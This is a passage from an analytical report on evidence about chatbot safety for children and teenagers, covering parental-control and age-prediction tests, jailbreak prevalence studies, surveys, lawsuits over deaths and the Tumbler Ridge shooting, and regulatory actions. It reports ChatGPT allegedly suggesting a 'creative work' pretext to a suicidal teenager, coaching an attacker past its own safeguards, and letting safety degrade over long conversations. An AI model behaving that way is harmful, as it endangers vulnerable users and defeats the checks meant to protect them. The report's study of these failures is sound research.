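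OpenAI offered another explanation, telling the Institute that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can work. It added this to its help page only after reviewing the draft. The company told the Associated Press that most of the testing might have finished before the controls were active. The Institute checked its records, found that some accounts had been linked for longer than three hours and others had not, and stood by its interpretation.

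The strength of this result depends on how many accounts had passed the three-hour mark, which the assessment gives only as "some". If alerts fire in a share q of such conversations, the chance of seeing none in n independent conversations is (1 − q)ⁿ. With 12 valid accounts, this chance falls below 5% once q exceeds 22%, so the test would rule out anything close to a reliable alert. With only four, q could be as high as 53% by the same threshold. In either case, a system that worked nearly every time would be very unlikely to produce no alerts.

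The inference about account history is weaker. The accounts that produced alerts had weeks of history, but they had also been linked for weeks, so either could explain the alerts. The Institute could separate the two explanations with little extra work by linking new accounts, leaving them unused for a day, and then running the same conversations. Even if OpenAI is entirely right, a family that set up the controls during a crisis would have had no protection for the first three hours and, until October, no way of knowing that.

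The Institute points out that some mental-health apps built for teenagers telephoned a parent within 15 minutes of a similar disclosure. At ChatGPT's scale, though, a lower threshold for alerts would result in many false alarms to parents. One of the personas lived with an abusive father and said that contacting him would put her in danger. A faster alert might have made her situation worse, and the Institute's recommendations do not resolve this problem.

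The testers also found that teenagers could get around some of the limits parents set on homework help and hours of use. OpenAI told Fried that it intentionally lets teenagers leave Study mode, ChatGPT's tutoring feature, during the hours a parent has chosen. The company said it had consulted teenagers and education experts, and wanted a flexible default setting rather than a mandatory one.

### Teenagers registered as adults

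To test OpenAI's age prediction, the Institute registered several accounts as 19-year-olds and used them as much younger users would. Over seven days, during and after school hours, the testers sent about 1,000 prompts about subjects such as puberty, middle-school homework and summer camp. In some prompts, they said they were 13. ChatGPT sometimes repeated that age in its replies, but it never moved an account to the teenage version or asked for proof of age.

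OpenAI says this is how the system should work. It told Fried that the system needs several signals, not just a stated age, and can take up to two weeks to make a prediction. Until then, users get some added protections, though weaker ones than in ChatGPT for Teens. The experiment shows that a child who registers as an adult can spend at least a week without the full protections. It does not prove that age prediction fails, because it lasted only seven days and a prediction can take 14. A parent could reasonably expect the full protections sooner, because OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* promises automatic placement for users who "state their age is between 13 and 17", without explaining that a statement made in conversation may not count.

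A chatbot could apply its stronger settings as soon as a user claims to be 13 and relax them if later evidence suggests the user is an adult. This could misclassify adults who write in a child's voice for fiction or ask questions on a child's behalf. But an adult wrongly placed in the teenage version can leave it by proving their age, while a child wrongly treated as an adult may never learn that other settings exist.

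### What an acted teenager can show

Researchers cannot ethically expose suicidal children to an untested chatbot, so acted personas are often the only way to test a product before it harms someone. They are well suited to proving that a weakness exists, because a filter that lets a harmful answer through to an account registered to a 13-year-old has failed even if an adult typed the messages. Personas also allow fair comparisons, because testers can send identical messages to different companies' chatbots or to successive versions of one.

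However, like laboratory success rates, these results are a poor guide to how often real users come to harm, because the testers choose the prompts and follow a script. A real teenager might close the app after an unhelpful answer, follow its advice to speak to a parent, or return every night for months. Common Sense Media's November 2025 assessment explicitly excludes whether teenagers follow a chatbot's advice and what happens to them afterward.

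The tests may also understate the danger. Adults posing as children may plainly state a problem that a real child would only hint at, and chatbots handle plain statements best, so filters could miss more crises in ordinary use than they do in tests. Ersoz and colleagues acknowledge that no child-development specialist checked their prompts, and that real children misspell, repeat themselves and wander off the subject.

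Role-played accounts are a particular problem when testing safeguards that depend on behaviour over time, such as OpenAI's age prediction. A week-old account that sends 1,000 messages about middle school looks more like a test than a child's account. A teenager's real account may hold a year of homework, jokes and arguments, which could help the system recognise the user's age or make it more likely to miss a sudden crisis. Testers could narrow this gap by using accounts for months before raising anything serious, and by basing their prompts on messages that teenagers and their families agree to share.

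## Conversation records and surveys of real users

Evidence on how often real users try to get past a filter comes from prompts people have posted online, public collections of conversations, developers' reports and surveys. These sources cover different groups and measure different things, so their percentages are hard to compare.

### Jailbreaks that people shared

In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts that people had shared between December 2022 and December 2023, mostly on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites. They classed 1,405 of them (9.3%) as jailbreaks, largely using tags that users had attached. As a check, three people labelled a random sample of 400 prompts and nearly always agreed with one another.

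The 9.3% figure is the proportion of shared prompts that counted as jailbreaks, and it depends heavily on where the researchers looked. All 225 prompts in a forum devoted to jailbreaks counted, compared with only 25 of 3,930 (0.6%) in a general prompt library. The figure also doesn't measure how often people use jailbreaks, because the number who copy each one may range from none to thousands.

The study is more informative about who supplies jailbreaks. Of the 803 accounts that shared one, 632 did so only once, but 28 accounts kept refining theirs for more than 100 days. One highly effective prompt stayed online for over 240 days. OpenAI responded, and about 71% of the jailbreaks worked less than a tenth of the time against the November 2023 version of ChatGPT.

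Forums also hold records of whole conversations. For *RICoTA*, Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2025) built 609 test prompts from exchanges with a social chatbot that users had posted on a Korean forum. Some users were testing the chatbot's limits, and some were trying to start sexual exchanges or "tame" it. Users of a companion chatbot may want different things than ChatGPT users do, and they probably post only the exchanges they find funny or surprising. The researchers were looking for jailbreak attempts, so their collection cannot show what share of conversations contained one.

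### Public collections of conversations

Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025), in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, did calculate such a share. They combined six public datasets containing 2.2 million conversations in total. Nearly 90% came from LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, two collections gathered through free public chat sites. The researchers used software to score both sides of each conversation for toxic language from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as the threshold.

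| User's side | Chatbot's side | How the study counts it | Conversations | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Toxic | Toxic | Successful jailbreak | 36,288 | 1.6% |
| Toxic | Not toxic | Failed jailbreak | 73,941 | 3.3% |
| All other conversations | | Normal | 2,114,400 | 95.0% |

On these figures, about 5% of conversations contained an attempt and a third of the attempts succeeded. But toxic language is a poor guide to whether someone is trying to bypass a filter. The study counts swearing at the chatbot as a jailbreak attempt but misses a polite request for malware. If a user asks for an obscene story and gets one, the study records a successful jailbreak, even though the user did nothing to evade a filter. The true share of attempts could therefore be well above or below 5%.

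The people in the datasets also differ from ChatGPT's users as a whole. About 3.5% of the conversations came from red-teaming events at the DEF CON security conference, where participants went to test chatbots. A free research site may also attract people who don't want to risk their own ChatGPT accounts.

In WildChat, the chatbots' replies became less toxic in June 2023 and mostly stayed that way, while users' messages stayed about as toxic as before. Creo and colleagues attribute the drop to updates to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. This suggests that a company can reduce harmful output even if users keep asking for the same things, at least with the models of that time.

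They also found that attempted jailbreaks were hardly more complex than ordinary conversations, and concluded that most users do not naturally develop sophisticated attacks. That may be true, but the method partly guarantees this result, because it would count a sophisticated attack written in inoffensive language as a normal conversation.

### What users do after a refusal

The earlier illustration of repeated tries assumed a user who tried 20 times. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat to estimate whether people continue at all after a refusal. By chance, a chatbot sometimes refuses a request from one user and answers a nearly identical one from another. Comparing the two users comes close to an experiment. The quantity of interest is

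τ = E[ Y(1) − Y(0) | T = 1 ]

T = 1 means that the chatbot's first reply was a refusal. Y(1) is 1 if the user would write again after a refusal and 0 if not, and Y(0) is the same for a user who gets an answer. τ is the average of Y(1) − Y(0) over conversations where T = 1. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same conversation, so Kireyev estimated the missing one from similar prompts.

The data were sufficient to study 13 combinations of model and dataset. In seven of them, a refusal reduced the share of users who wrote again by between 2.9 and 17.4 percentage points, with the largest fall for the original GPT-4 of March 2023. The other six showed no clear effect. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the estimate was a rise of 8.2 points (95% interval −5.9 to 22.2), which Kireyev attributes to a group of persistent users who retried refused requests.

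So a refusal drives some people away, and a small group may account for a large part of all attempts. But the measure covers only one conversation, so someone who opened a new chat or moved to a less strict chatbot would appear to have given up. Someone who wrote again may also have changed the subject instead of trying again.

Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, screened a nearly representative sample of 3,270 UK adults in June and July 2024, then analysed answers from 906 who used a chatbot at least weekly. They asked participants who remembered a refusal whether they had ever tried to make the chatbot "output something it intentionally refused to at first". Of these participants, 114 had tried once and 117 several times. These 231 people are a quarter of all 906, or 28% of the 834 on whom the researchers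 based their percentage.

The proportion is much higher among the 351 participants who remembered a refusal, about two-thirds of whom had tried to get past one. This doesn't contradict Kireyev's results, because a person who accepted nine refusals and tried to get past the tenth would answer yes.

Participants could give several motives. Exploring the chatbot's limits (129 people), entertainment (121) and getting particular information (120) were about equally common. One person was writing a book and wanted a gory scene. Another said the chatbot had misunderstood a harmless request. The survey therefore counts people correcting an over-refusal along with people disguising a harmful request. It had no question about whether the attempts worked. It also covered only adults, and companies have since replaced the models that every chatbot ran on at the time.

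### What developers report

Developers have far better records than any researcher, but they mostly publish selected cases. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that it had disrupted more than 40 networks of malicious users since February 2024. The next month, Anthropic described how a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude in attacks on about 30 organisations, a few of which succeeded. The attackers had claimed to be doing legitimate security testing and had divided the work into harmless-looking tasks, a method Glukhov and colleagues had analysed in theory two years earlier.

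Readers cannot calculate a rate of misuse from these reports, because the reports include only the cases that the companies' own monitoring caught and do not give the number of conversations searched. If a company bans more accounts one year than the last, misuse may have grown or detection may have improved.

Counts of user complaints have the same weakness. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, published figures from four companion chatbot services for July to September 2025 in *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*. Character.AI confirmed 1,527 user reports about child sexual exploitation and abuse and 642 about self-harm, while Nomi confirmed two of each. This difference isn't evidence that Nomi was safer, because Character.AI is much more widely used, at least by Australian children, and Nomi had no staff dedicated to safety or moderation.

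In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That was about 1.2 million of the 800 million weekly users it reported that month. By September 2026, ChatGPT had more than 1 billion weekly users, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute. At the same rate, about 1.5 million people a week would now have such conversations, but the rate may have changed with new models and a different mix of users.

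The estimate is sensitive to errors because the signs are rare. If the detection system wrongly flagged 0.05% of all users, those errors would make up a third of the estimate.

The 0.15% figure measures how many people may need help. It does not measure bypassing, since most of them may never have tried to get round a filter, or how well the chatbot replied. But it does indicate how many people could be affected if the chatbot fails without any attempt to bypass its filters. If ChatGPT gave a harmful answer to 1% of these 1.2 million people, 12,000 people a week would receive one.

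### Surveys of children and teenagers

Three surveys from 2026 measure how many young people use chatbots.

| Country | Sample | What the survey counted | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK | 2,004 children aged 8–17, and their parents | Used an AI chatbot in the past six months | 81% |
| US | 1,211 people aged 9–17 | Ever used AI in their free time | 65% |
| Australia | 1,950 children aged 10–17 | Ever used an AI assistant or companion | 79% |

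Ofcom, the communications regulator, announced the UK figures on 24 November in *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026). Sources differ on which age group the 81% covers. Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* applies it to 11- to 17-year-olds and compares it with 64% of adults. Children of the Digital Age's *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026) applies it to internet users aged 8 to 17. Ofcom's headline is consistent with either version. According to PocketGamer.biz's *Ofcom warns children remain exposed to online safety risks across platforms*, an earlier Ofcom report found that 56% of children aged 8 to 17 had used "AI tools". Use has probably grown since then, but the different wording makes it hard to tell by how much.

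Wording matters even more when surveys ask why children use chatbots. In the UK, 9% of users aged 8 to 17 had turned to one for company or someone to talk to, compared with 53% for schoolwork. In Australia, 54% of users had used one for what eSafety calls "companion-type purposes". That category is much wider and includes advice about physical health (33%), advice about what to do in a situation (33%), talking about feelings or challenges (22%) and advice about mental health (20%). A child who asks ChatGPT about self-harm might not call that seeking company, so the 9% probably understates how many children bring personal problems to chatbots.

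The US figure comes from Common Sense Media's general survey of young people's media use. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) reports that 36% of 9-year-olds and 55% of 11-year-olds had used an AI chatbot or companion, though the most popular chatbots set a minimum age of 13. The Institute's separate AI Census found that 67% of 9- to 17-year-olds had used AI chatbots, and 40% of the whole age group mentioned ChatGPT.

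These figures are the closest thing to survey evidence that children get past age limits. Some of the younger children must have used a chatbot against its rules, but the figures don't show how. A child may have typed a false birthdate to get around an age check, or may have used a chatbot without bypassing one, by borrowing a parent's account or using Gemini with a parent's permission.

The published results from these surveys don't show how many young people have tried to get round a chatbot's limits or age check, though eSafety has yet to publish its full survey. Grosse and Ebert's question would be a reasonable starting point for a survey of teenagers, but it would need to separate rewording a misunderstood question from copying a known jailbreak. Researchers would also need to ask separately about giving a false age, and do so out of parents' hearing, since children may not admit to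 breaking rules in front of their parents.

### The missing denominator

Nobody outside the companies knows how many jailbreak attempts users make or how many succeed. The number of successes is

N × a × s

where N is the number of conversations, a is the share that contain an attempt and s is the share of attempts that succeed. Laboratory experiments estimate s, but for requests and attackers that the researchers chose. Creo and colleagues' 5% is an estimate of a for unusual users and by a doubtful measure. At 100 million conversations a day, a value of 5% for a would mean 5 million attempts a day, while 0.1% would mean 100,000. The public evidence cannot rule out either.

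Some outside records also omit the chatbot's replies. Children of the Digital Age describes a study in which researchers could read only what young people typed, so they could not tell which requests succeeded. The sexualised images Grok produced in January 2026 were unusual because many appeared publicly on X, where outsiders could count them. Lawsuits over individual deaths have made parts of other conversations public, but these are the cases with the worst outcomes.

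A company could estimate the number of attempts from its own records:

attempts ≈ F × f + U × u

F is the number of conversations a company's filters flagged, and f is the share of those that human reviewers confirm as attempts. U is the number the filters did not flag, and u is the share of those that contain an attempt anyway. Companies know F and U, and they can estimate f by checking a modest sample of flagged conversations. Estimating u is harder because attempts are rare among unflagged conversations, but u also affects the total more because U is so much larger than F. In the earlier illustration, the filter flagged about 500,000 of 100 million conversations a day. If reviewers confirmed 2% of those, that would be 10,000 attempts. If one in 100,000 unflagged conversations contained an attempt, the total would rise by only about 1,000, but if one in 1,000 did, it would rise by almost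 100,000.

Measuring such a small share requires a large random sample. If one in 10,000 unflagged conversations contained an attempt to bypass the filters, a sample of a million would include about 100, enough to estimate the rate to within about 20%. Because a million conversations are too many for people to read, software could sort them first, and reviewers could then check samples of those it selected and those it rejected.

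To find s, the company would also have to record whether each attempt produced harmful content. Separate results for each type of harm and age group would be much more useful than one total, because a low overall rate could hide a high one for teenagers asking about eating disorders. Linking conversations from the same account would show how many people retry after a refusal, including in a new chat. For age checks, the equivalent data are the number of accounts moved to teenage settings, the number of users who then proved they were adults, and an estimate of how many children the system missed.

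Privacy is a weak reason to withhold the totals, even if it justifies keeping such conversations from outsiders. OpenAI's estimate of suicidal planning came from the same kind of private record and identified nobody. A commercial worry may be harder to overcome, since a company that searched carefully for missed attempts would report more of them than a competitor that did not. Companies' figures would be fairly comparable only if they used the same definitions and sampling method.

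## Deaths, violence and private lawsuits

The conversations made public by lawsuits over deaths and attacks contain far more detail than surveys or test scores, but they cover very few people.

### What one case can establish

A lawsuit of this kind describes one case in detail. A full transcript can prove that a chatbot gave a harmful answer. It also shows what the user wrote beforehand, so a reader can judge whether the user bypassed a filter or simply asked.

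One case can't establish how often this happens, and the number of cases is a poor guide too. Families usually examine a chat history after a death, and conversations that helped don't lead to lawsuits. If ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users died by suicide at about the world average rate of 9 per 100,000 a year, there would be some 81,000 deaths a year even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone. Some of those people would have discussed suicide with it. Hundreds of lawsuits could therefore occur whether the chatbot raises the overall risk, lowers it or leaves it unchanged.

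Causation depends on what the person would have done without the chatbot, which a transcript doesn't settle. Courts still have to decide, and they ask a narrower question than a scientist would. A California jury decides whether the defendant's conduct was, more likely than not, a substantial factor in the harm, even if it wasn't the only one. Before a trial, the public mostly sees transcript excerpts that each side's lawyers chose.

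### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco that August. According to the *First Amended Complaint* by their lawyers, Edelson PC, Adam began using ChatGPT for homework in September 2024 and was confiding in it by late autumn. By March 2025, the complaint says, he was using its GPT-4o model for nearly four hours a day.

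The parents allege that the safeguards weakened gradually. ChatGPT often responded to a worrying message with sympathy or crisis resources, then kept talking and answered more specific questions. In one exchange, it withheld an answer until Adam falsely said it was for creative work. The lawyers say ChatGPT had suggested that possibility shortly before. This exchange fits the definition of a jailbreak, though a very simple one. In many others, Adam stated his intentions openly and still received harmful answers. If the excerpts are representative, most of the alleged failures occurred without a jailbreak.

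The lawyers also say that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. Flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. OpenAI's systems never ended a conversation. The lawyers consider the last photograph Adam uploaded the clearest sign of immediate danger, but the software gave it a score of 0%.

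On these figures, the classifier missed the most urgent message but had flagged many earlier ones. A rule that counted flags across the account would have picked Adam out weeks before he died, even at the 90% threshold. Only OpenAI could work out how many other accounts it would have picked out, and how many of those belonged to people in no danger.

The parents blame changes in OpenAI's instructions to the model. Until May 2024, OpenAI's guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse self-harm content. Five days before GPT-4o's launch, OpenAI told the model to give users space to feel heard and not to leave the conversation. In February 2025, it removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content and told the model to take extra care instead. The parents say OpenAI did this to keep users engaged.

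A company might also make such a change for an innocent reason, to avoid refusing harmless requests. The lawyers themselves write that the rules still required ChatGPT to refuse self-harm requests while assuming good intentions. OpenAI may have meant to let ChatGPT discuss suicide but not help with it. In that case, the main failure was that the model could not keep the two apart over several months.

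### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI responded in court on 25 November 2025. It denied that ChatGPT caused the death and said the chatbot had directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). Adam had told ChatGPT that he had suicidal thoughts for years before using it, and that people he turned to for help had ignored him.

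The company's other defence was that Adam had broken its terms. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI cited rules that require users under 18 to have a parent's permission and forbid anyone to use ChatGPT for self-harm or bypass its safety measures. In the filing, quoted by Futurism, OpenAI attributed any harm at least partly to Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use". Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT in the way OpenAI programmed it to act.

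The 100 referrals are consistent with the parents' account. In the McGill audit, chatbots sometimes offered a crisis resource and later gave the harmful content in the same conversation. Adam's history complicates causation, because it makes it harder to say what would have happened without ChatGPT. But he had told the chatbot about that history, which supports the parents' argument that the system had enough information to recognise the danger.

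The complete transcripts would help resolve this. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says that the original complaint quoted the chats selectively and that the company gave the court the transcripts under seal. By 17 December, the family had chosen to keep only some of them sealed.

On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy signed a Superior Court order that grouped the case with at least eight others. One San Francisco court will handle the pretrial work for all of them, according to *Case Update* by Tech Justice Law, a legal group that represents some of the plaintiffs. The number of lawsuits keeps growing. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counted five new private suits in one October week, when eight state attorneys general also sued. Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three suits that week, one over the death of a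 15-year-old. On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* still described OpenAI's legal responsibility as an open question.

### Why long conversations are harder

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged in a blog post that its safeguards worked best in short exchanges. In long ones, it wrote, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". ChatGPT might name a suicide hotline when a user first mentioned suicide but, after many messages, give an answer that broke its own rules. OpenAI was describing a general weakness rather than Adam's case, but his parents allege a similar pattern.

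The parents' lawyers also cite test results that OpenAI released with GPT-5 in August 2025. On requests for self-harm instructions, GPT-4o scored 100% in single-prompt tests but 73.5% in conversations of several turns. The longer tests may also have contained harder requests, so length may not explain the whole drop. Even so, the perfect score was very weak evidence of how the model would respond to someone who talked to it for hours.

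Long use would be risky even if safeguards never weakened. Suppose a chatbot handles each dangerous message correctly 99% of the time, with independent errors. The chance that it handles 377 such messages without a single mistake is

0.99^377 ≈ 0.02,

or about 2%. On average it would make nearly four mistakes. A model that also becomes less reliable as the conversation grows would do worse.

OpenAI has since made several changes besides adding parental controls. *An update on our mental health-related work* (OpenAI, February 2026) describes new tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health, but gives no results from them. It also announces a planned feature that would let adults choose someone to be notified if the user might need support. In November 2025, Common Sense Media found that GPT-5's responses were still much weaker in long conversations than in short ones, so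 replacing GPT-4o had not solved the problem by then.

### The shooting at Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account the previous June. CIPPIC, a Canadian law clinic, says that automated systems had flagged conversations describing gun violence. CP24 (2026) reported that OpenAI's staff considered telling the police but decided the conversations did not warrant it.

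*Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, by the plaintiffs' law firm Edelson PC, summarises a fuller report in the Wall Street Journal. About a dozen OpenAI employees reviewed the account. Some wanted to contact the police, but the company's leaders decided against it. OpenAI said the case had not met its threshold for a referral.

The account-level filter found the user and led to a ban, but OpenAI did not pass the warning on. CFJC Today's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026) reports that the user evaded the ban with a second account, which the company discovered only after police named the attacker. Opening a second account bypasses an account check, but it isn't a jailbreak.

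OpenAI told the Canadian government that it would refer the banned account to police if it discovered the account today, according to *Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account*. This is a significant change of policy, but a referral in June 2025 would not necessarily have prevented the attack. That depends on what the police knew and could lawfully have done then, eight months before the attack.

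The attacker may also have jailbroken ChatGPT. In September 2026, Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had advised the attacker on how to get round its own safeguards and obtain information about violent scenarios, according to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret*. Victims, families and the province of British Columbia have sued OpenAI, which accuses them of quoting the conversations selectively. On 7 December, OpenAI asked federal courts to dismiss the suits, saying that ChatGPT had refused the attacker's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. TechCrunch reported these figures, which Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) summarises.

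The model's 1,800 refusals to one person are evidence that its filters often worked. They don't show how many harmful requests it answered, and a few answers could matter more than all the refusals. The refusals may also help the plaintiffs, who can argue that so many refusals gave the company ample warning.

The public may soon be able to check some of these claims. *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered OpenAI to release the logs on 8 December. She allowed the company to remove identifying details and anything that could help someone make weapons or plan an attack.

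### Advice about medication

A suit from October 2026 concerns medical advice rather than violence or suicide. The parents of Bowen Wan, a woman with epilepsy, allege that ChatGPT planned how she should stop taking the medicine that controlled her seizures, and that she died as a result. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports their claim that the chatbot was in effect practising medicine without a licence. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) notes that no court has tested whether the advice contributed to her death.

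As the parents describe it, this was a default failure, but the request may also have been one that no filter was meant to stop. People ask chatbots about medicines for good reasons, and Canada's Bill C-34 does not list bad medical advice among its harms. A classifier that looks for signs of self-harm would be unlikely to block a patient who wants to feel better. A safer answer would probably have explained the danger of stopping without a doctor and declined to draw up a schedule. That depends more on the model's judgment than on a stricter list of banned topics.

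### Is a chatbot a defective product?

The Raines make product-liability and negligence claims. Under California's product-liability law, a company can be liable for a defective design even if it was not careless. A design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if its risks outweigh its benefits. The Raines say that GPT-4o's memory, its flattery and its readiness to continue any conversation made users dependent on it. They also argue that OpenAI could have ended dangerous conversations, because ChatGPT already refused requests for copyrighted text.

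That comparison is limited because suddenly ending a conversation may leave a person in crisis worse off, while refusing to provide song lyrics does little harm. But OpenAI could have refused the specific information without ending the chat, kept offering help and sent the case to a human reviewer.

In a separate failure-to-warn claim, the parents argue that OpenAI knew its safeguards weakened over time and did not tell users. The August 2025 blog post helps their case because OpenAI described the weakness as something it had learned over time. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, OpenAI points to terms that tell users not to rely on ChatGPT as their only source of facts. But warning users that answers may be wrong is different from warning them that safeguards may weaken.

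OpenAI has called ChatGPT a "software based service" in the coordinated cases, and the National Law Review expects that this would decide the matter if a court agreed. Such a ruling would damage the product-liability claims, but the negligence claims could survive because service providers must also take reasonable care.

Courts may not need to decide whether ChatGPT as a whole is a product. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) describes courts asking whether a particular software feature, such as a default setting or a safeguard, works like the parts of a product that the law already covers. Under this approach, a parental control or a crisis classifier could be defective even if the text of an answer is not a product.

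### Misuse and broken terms

A manufacturer is generally responsible for misuse that it could reasonably have foreseen. In California, misuse defeats a product claim completely only if it was the sole cause of the harm and was so extraordinary that the manufacturer could not have foreseen it. Lesser fault by the user can still reduce the damages.

This makes the misuse defence difficult for a chatbot company. OpenAI forbids users to bypass its safeguards and employs people to try to bypass them, so it plainly expects some users to do so. It also knew that teenagers used ChatGPT, and a rule that children need permission does little if nobody checks whether they have it. The parents allege that the chatbot's memory recorded Adam's age.

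OpenAI can reasonably reply that a company can expect jailbreaks in general without being able to stop each one. If it took sensible precautions and a user worked hard to defeat them, a jury might well find the design acceptable. The user's effort should therefore matter a great deal. An expert who spends seven hours finding a new technique is very different from a teenager who gives a one-line excuse, especially if the chatbot suggested the excuse.

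The contract argument is probably weaker than the misuse argument. California generally lets minors cancel their contracts. People injured by someone else's use of ChatGPT, such as the victims at Tumbler Ridge, also never agreed to its terms for that use. A user's breach of the terms may still be relevant as evidence of how the user behaved.

### A duty to warn other people

The main dispute in the shooting cases is whether OpenAI owed a legal duty to people outside the conversation. American law doesn't usually require one person to protect another from a third party. *Tarasoff*, a 1976 California decision, made an important exception when it held that a therapist may have to act if a patient seriously threatens an identifiable victim.

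OpenAI argues in the Tumbler Ridge cases that it has no such duty. It made a similar argument about the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company says it could not have known what the attacker planned. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs have a stronger answer to that argument because OpenAI employees had read the conversations and debated calling the police. But OpenAI has no clinical relationship with its hundreds of millions of users, and a broad duty could lead it to report many people who were writing fiction or venting anger.

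### Free speech and third-party content

AI companies can also argue that the US First Amendment protects a chatbot's output. Character.AI, a companion chatbot company, made this argument in *Garcia*, a suit over a teenager's death. According to the National Law Review, the judge let the company invoke its users' right to receive speech but was not prepared to hold that the output was protected speech. The ruling came early in the case, so the company could still raise the argument again.

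Another possible defence is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. For example, a forum is usually not liable for a dangerous message that a user posts. But a chatbot composes its own answers, and the statute counts anyone who helps to create information, even in part, as a provider of it. A company could reply that the answer draws on other people's writing and on the user's prompt. That argument is hard to reconcile with companies' descriptions of their models as systems that produce new text.

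Plaintiffs have also avoided Section 230 by suing over design instead of content. Atkins (2025) reports in *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss* that a California judge refused to apply Section 230 immunity to claims that social media platforms harmed young users' mental health, and sent three cases to trial. Those platforms mostly carry other people's posts, so a chatbot company seems to have a weaker claim to immunity.

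### Rulings on procedure and access

Several other rulings have gone against OpenAI, but on narrower questions. In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg let the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, continue its federal suit. The estate says ChatGPT fed a mentally ill man's delusions, which would be another default failure. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI had argued the case was too similar to one in state court. The state case concerns the mother's death, and the federal one concerns Soelberg's own (Daily Journal, 2026). Seeborg decided only that both could proceed.

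That same month, a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to keep blocking the ChatGPT account of a man who was allegedly stalking his former girlfriend, and to give her lawyers his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. She had requested urgent protection, saying he would return to ChatGPT to plan threats and violence. OpenAI said it had suspended the account as soon as it learned of the situation, while her lawyer said the company had refused to act for months.

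Orders to hand over records could matter even in cases that OpenAI wins. Chambers notes that defendants may have to disclose design decisions, internal tests and risk assessments long before trial. These documents could include figures on how often OpenAI's tests found failures in long conversations and how many accounts its staff flagged without telling anyone.

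## What regulators have found by investigation

Regulators can demand internal records without waiting for a lawsuit, and in many countries they can fine a company that refuses. They can ask about things that outside testers cannot find out, such as how many people work on safety or whether anyone assessed a feature before its release. But their investigations take months or years, and much of what companies hand over stays confidential.

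Official actions also differ in how much they prove. An order to supply information is not an accusation. A lawsuit contains allegations. A provisional finding is a regulator's view before the company has replied in full. A final decision comes after that reply, though a court may still overturn it.

| Matter | Stage by early December 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Australia: notices to four companion chatbots | Published findings, but no ruling that a company broke the law |
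| Italy: fine on OpenAI | Regulator's decision, which OpenAI said it would appeal |
| UK: Ofcom's investigation of X | Open, with no provisional finding |
| EU: European Commission's investigation of X over Grok | Open |
| Canada: privacy investigation of X and xAI | Final findings of a violation, which the regulator cannot enforce itself |
| US: Federal Trade Commission's orders to seven companies | Information-gathering, with no accusation |
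| US: suits by Florida and eight other states against OpenAI | Allegations |

### Australia's questions to companion chatbots

On 16 October 2025, Australia's eSafety Commissioner sent notices to the companies behind four companion chatbots: Chai, Character.AI, Chub AI and Nomi. The companies had to explain how they had protected children between July and September that year. eSafety announced its findings in March 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *eSafety Commissioner published interim findings concerning Chai Research (Chai) compliance* describes the findings on Chai as interim, with a full report due in May.

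The notices concerned the Basic Online Safety Expectations, a set of government standards. A company can be penalised for not answering a notice, but failing to meet the standards is not in itself an offence. The regulator therefore identified weaknesses without ruling that anyone broke the law.

All four services relied on app-store age ratings, users' self-reported ages, or both. Apple's age check worked only if a parent had switched on parental controls. In the survey of 10- to 17-year-olds mentioned earlier, eSafety found that 5% had used an AI companion or assistant meant for adults. The figure doesn't separate those who gave a false age from those who faced no check.

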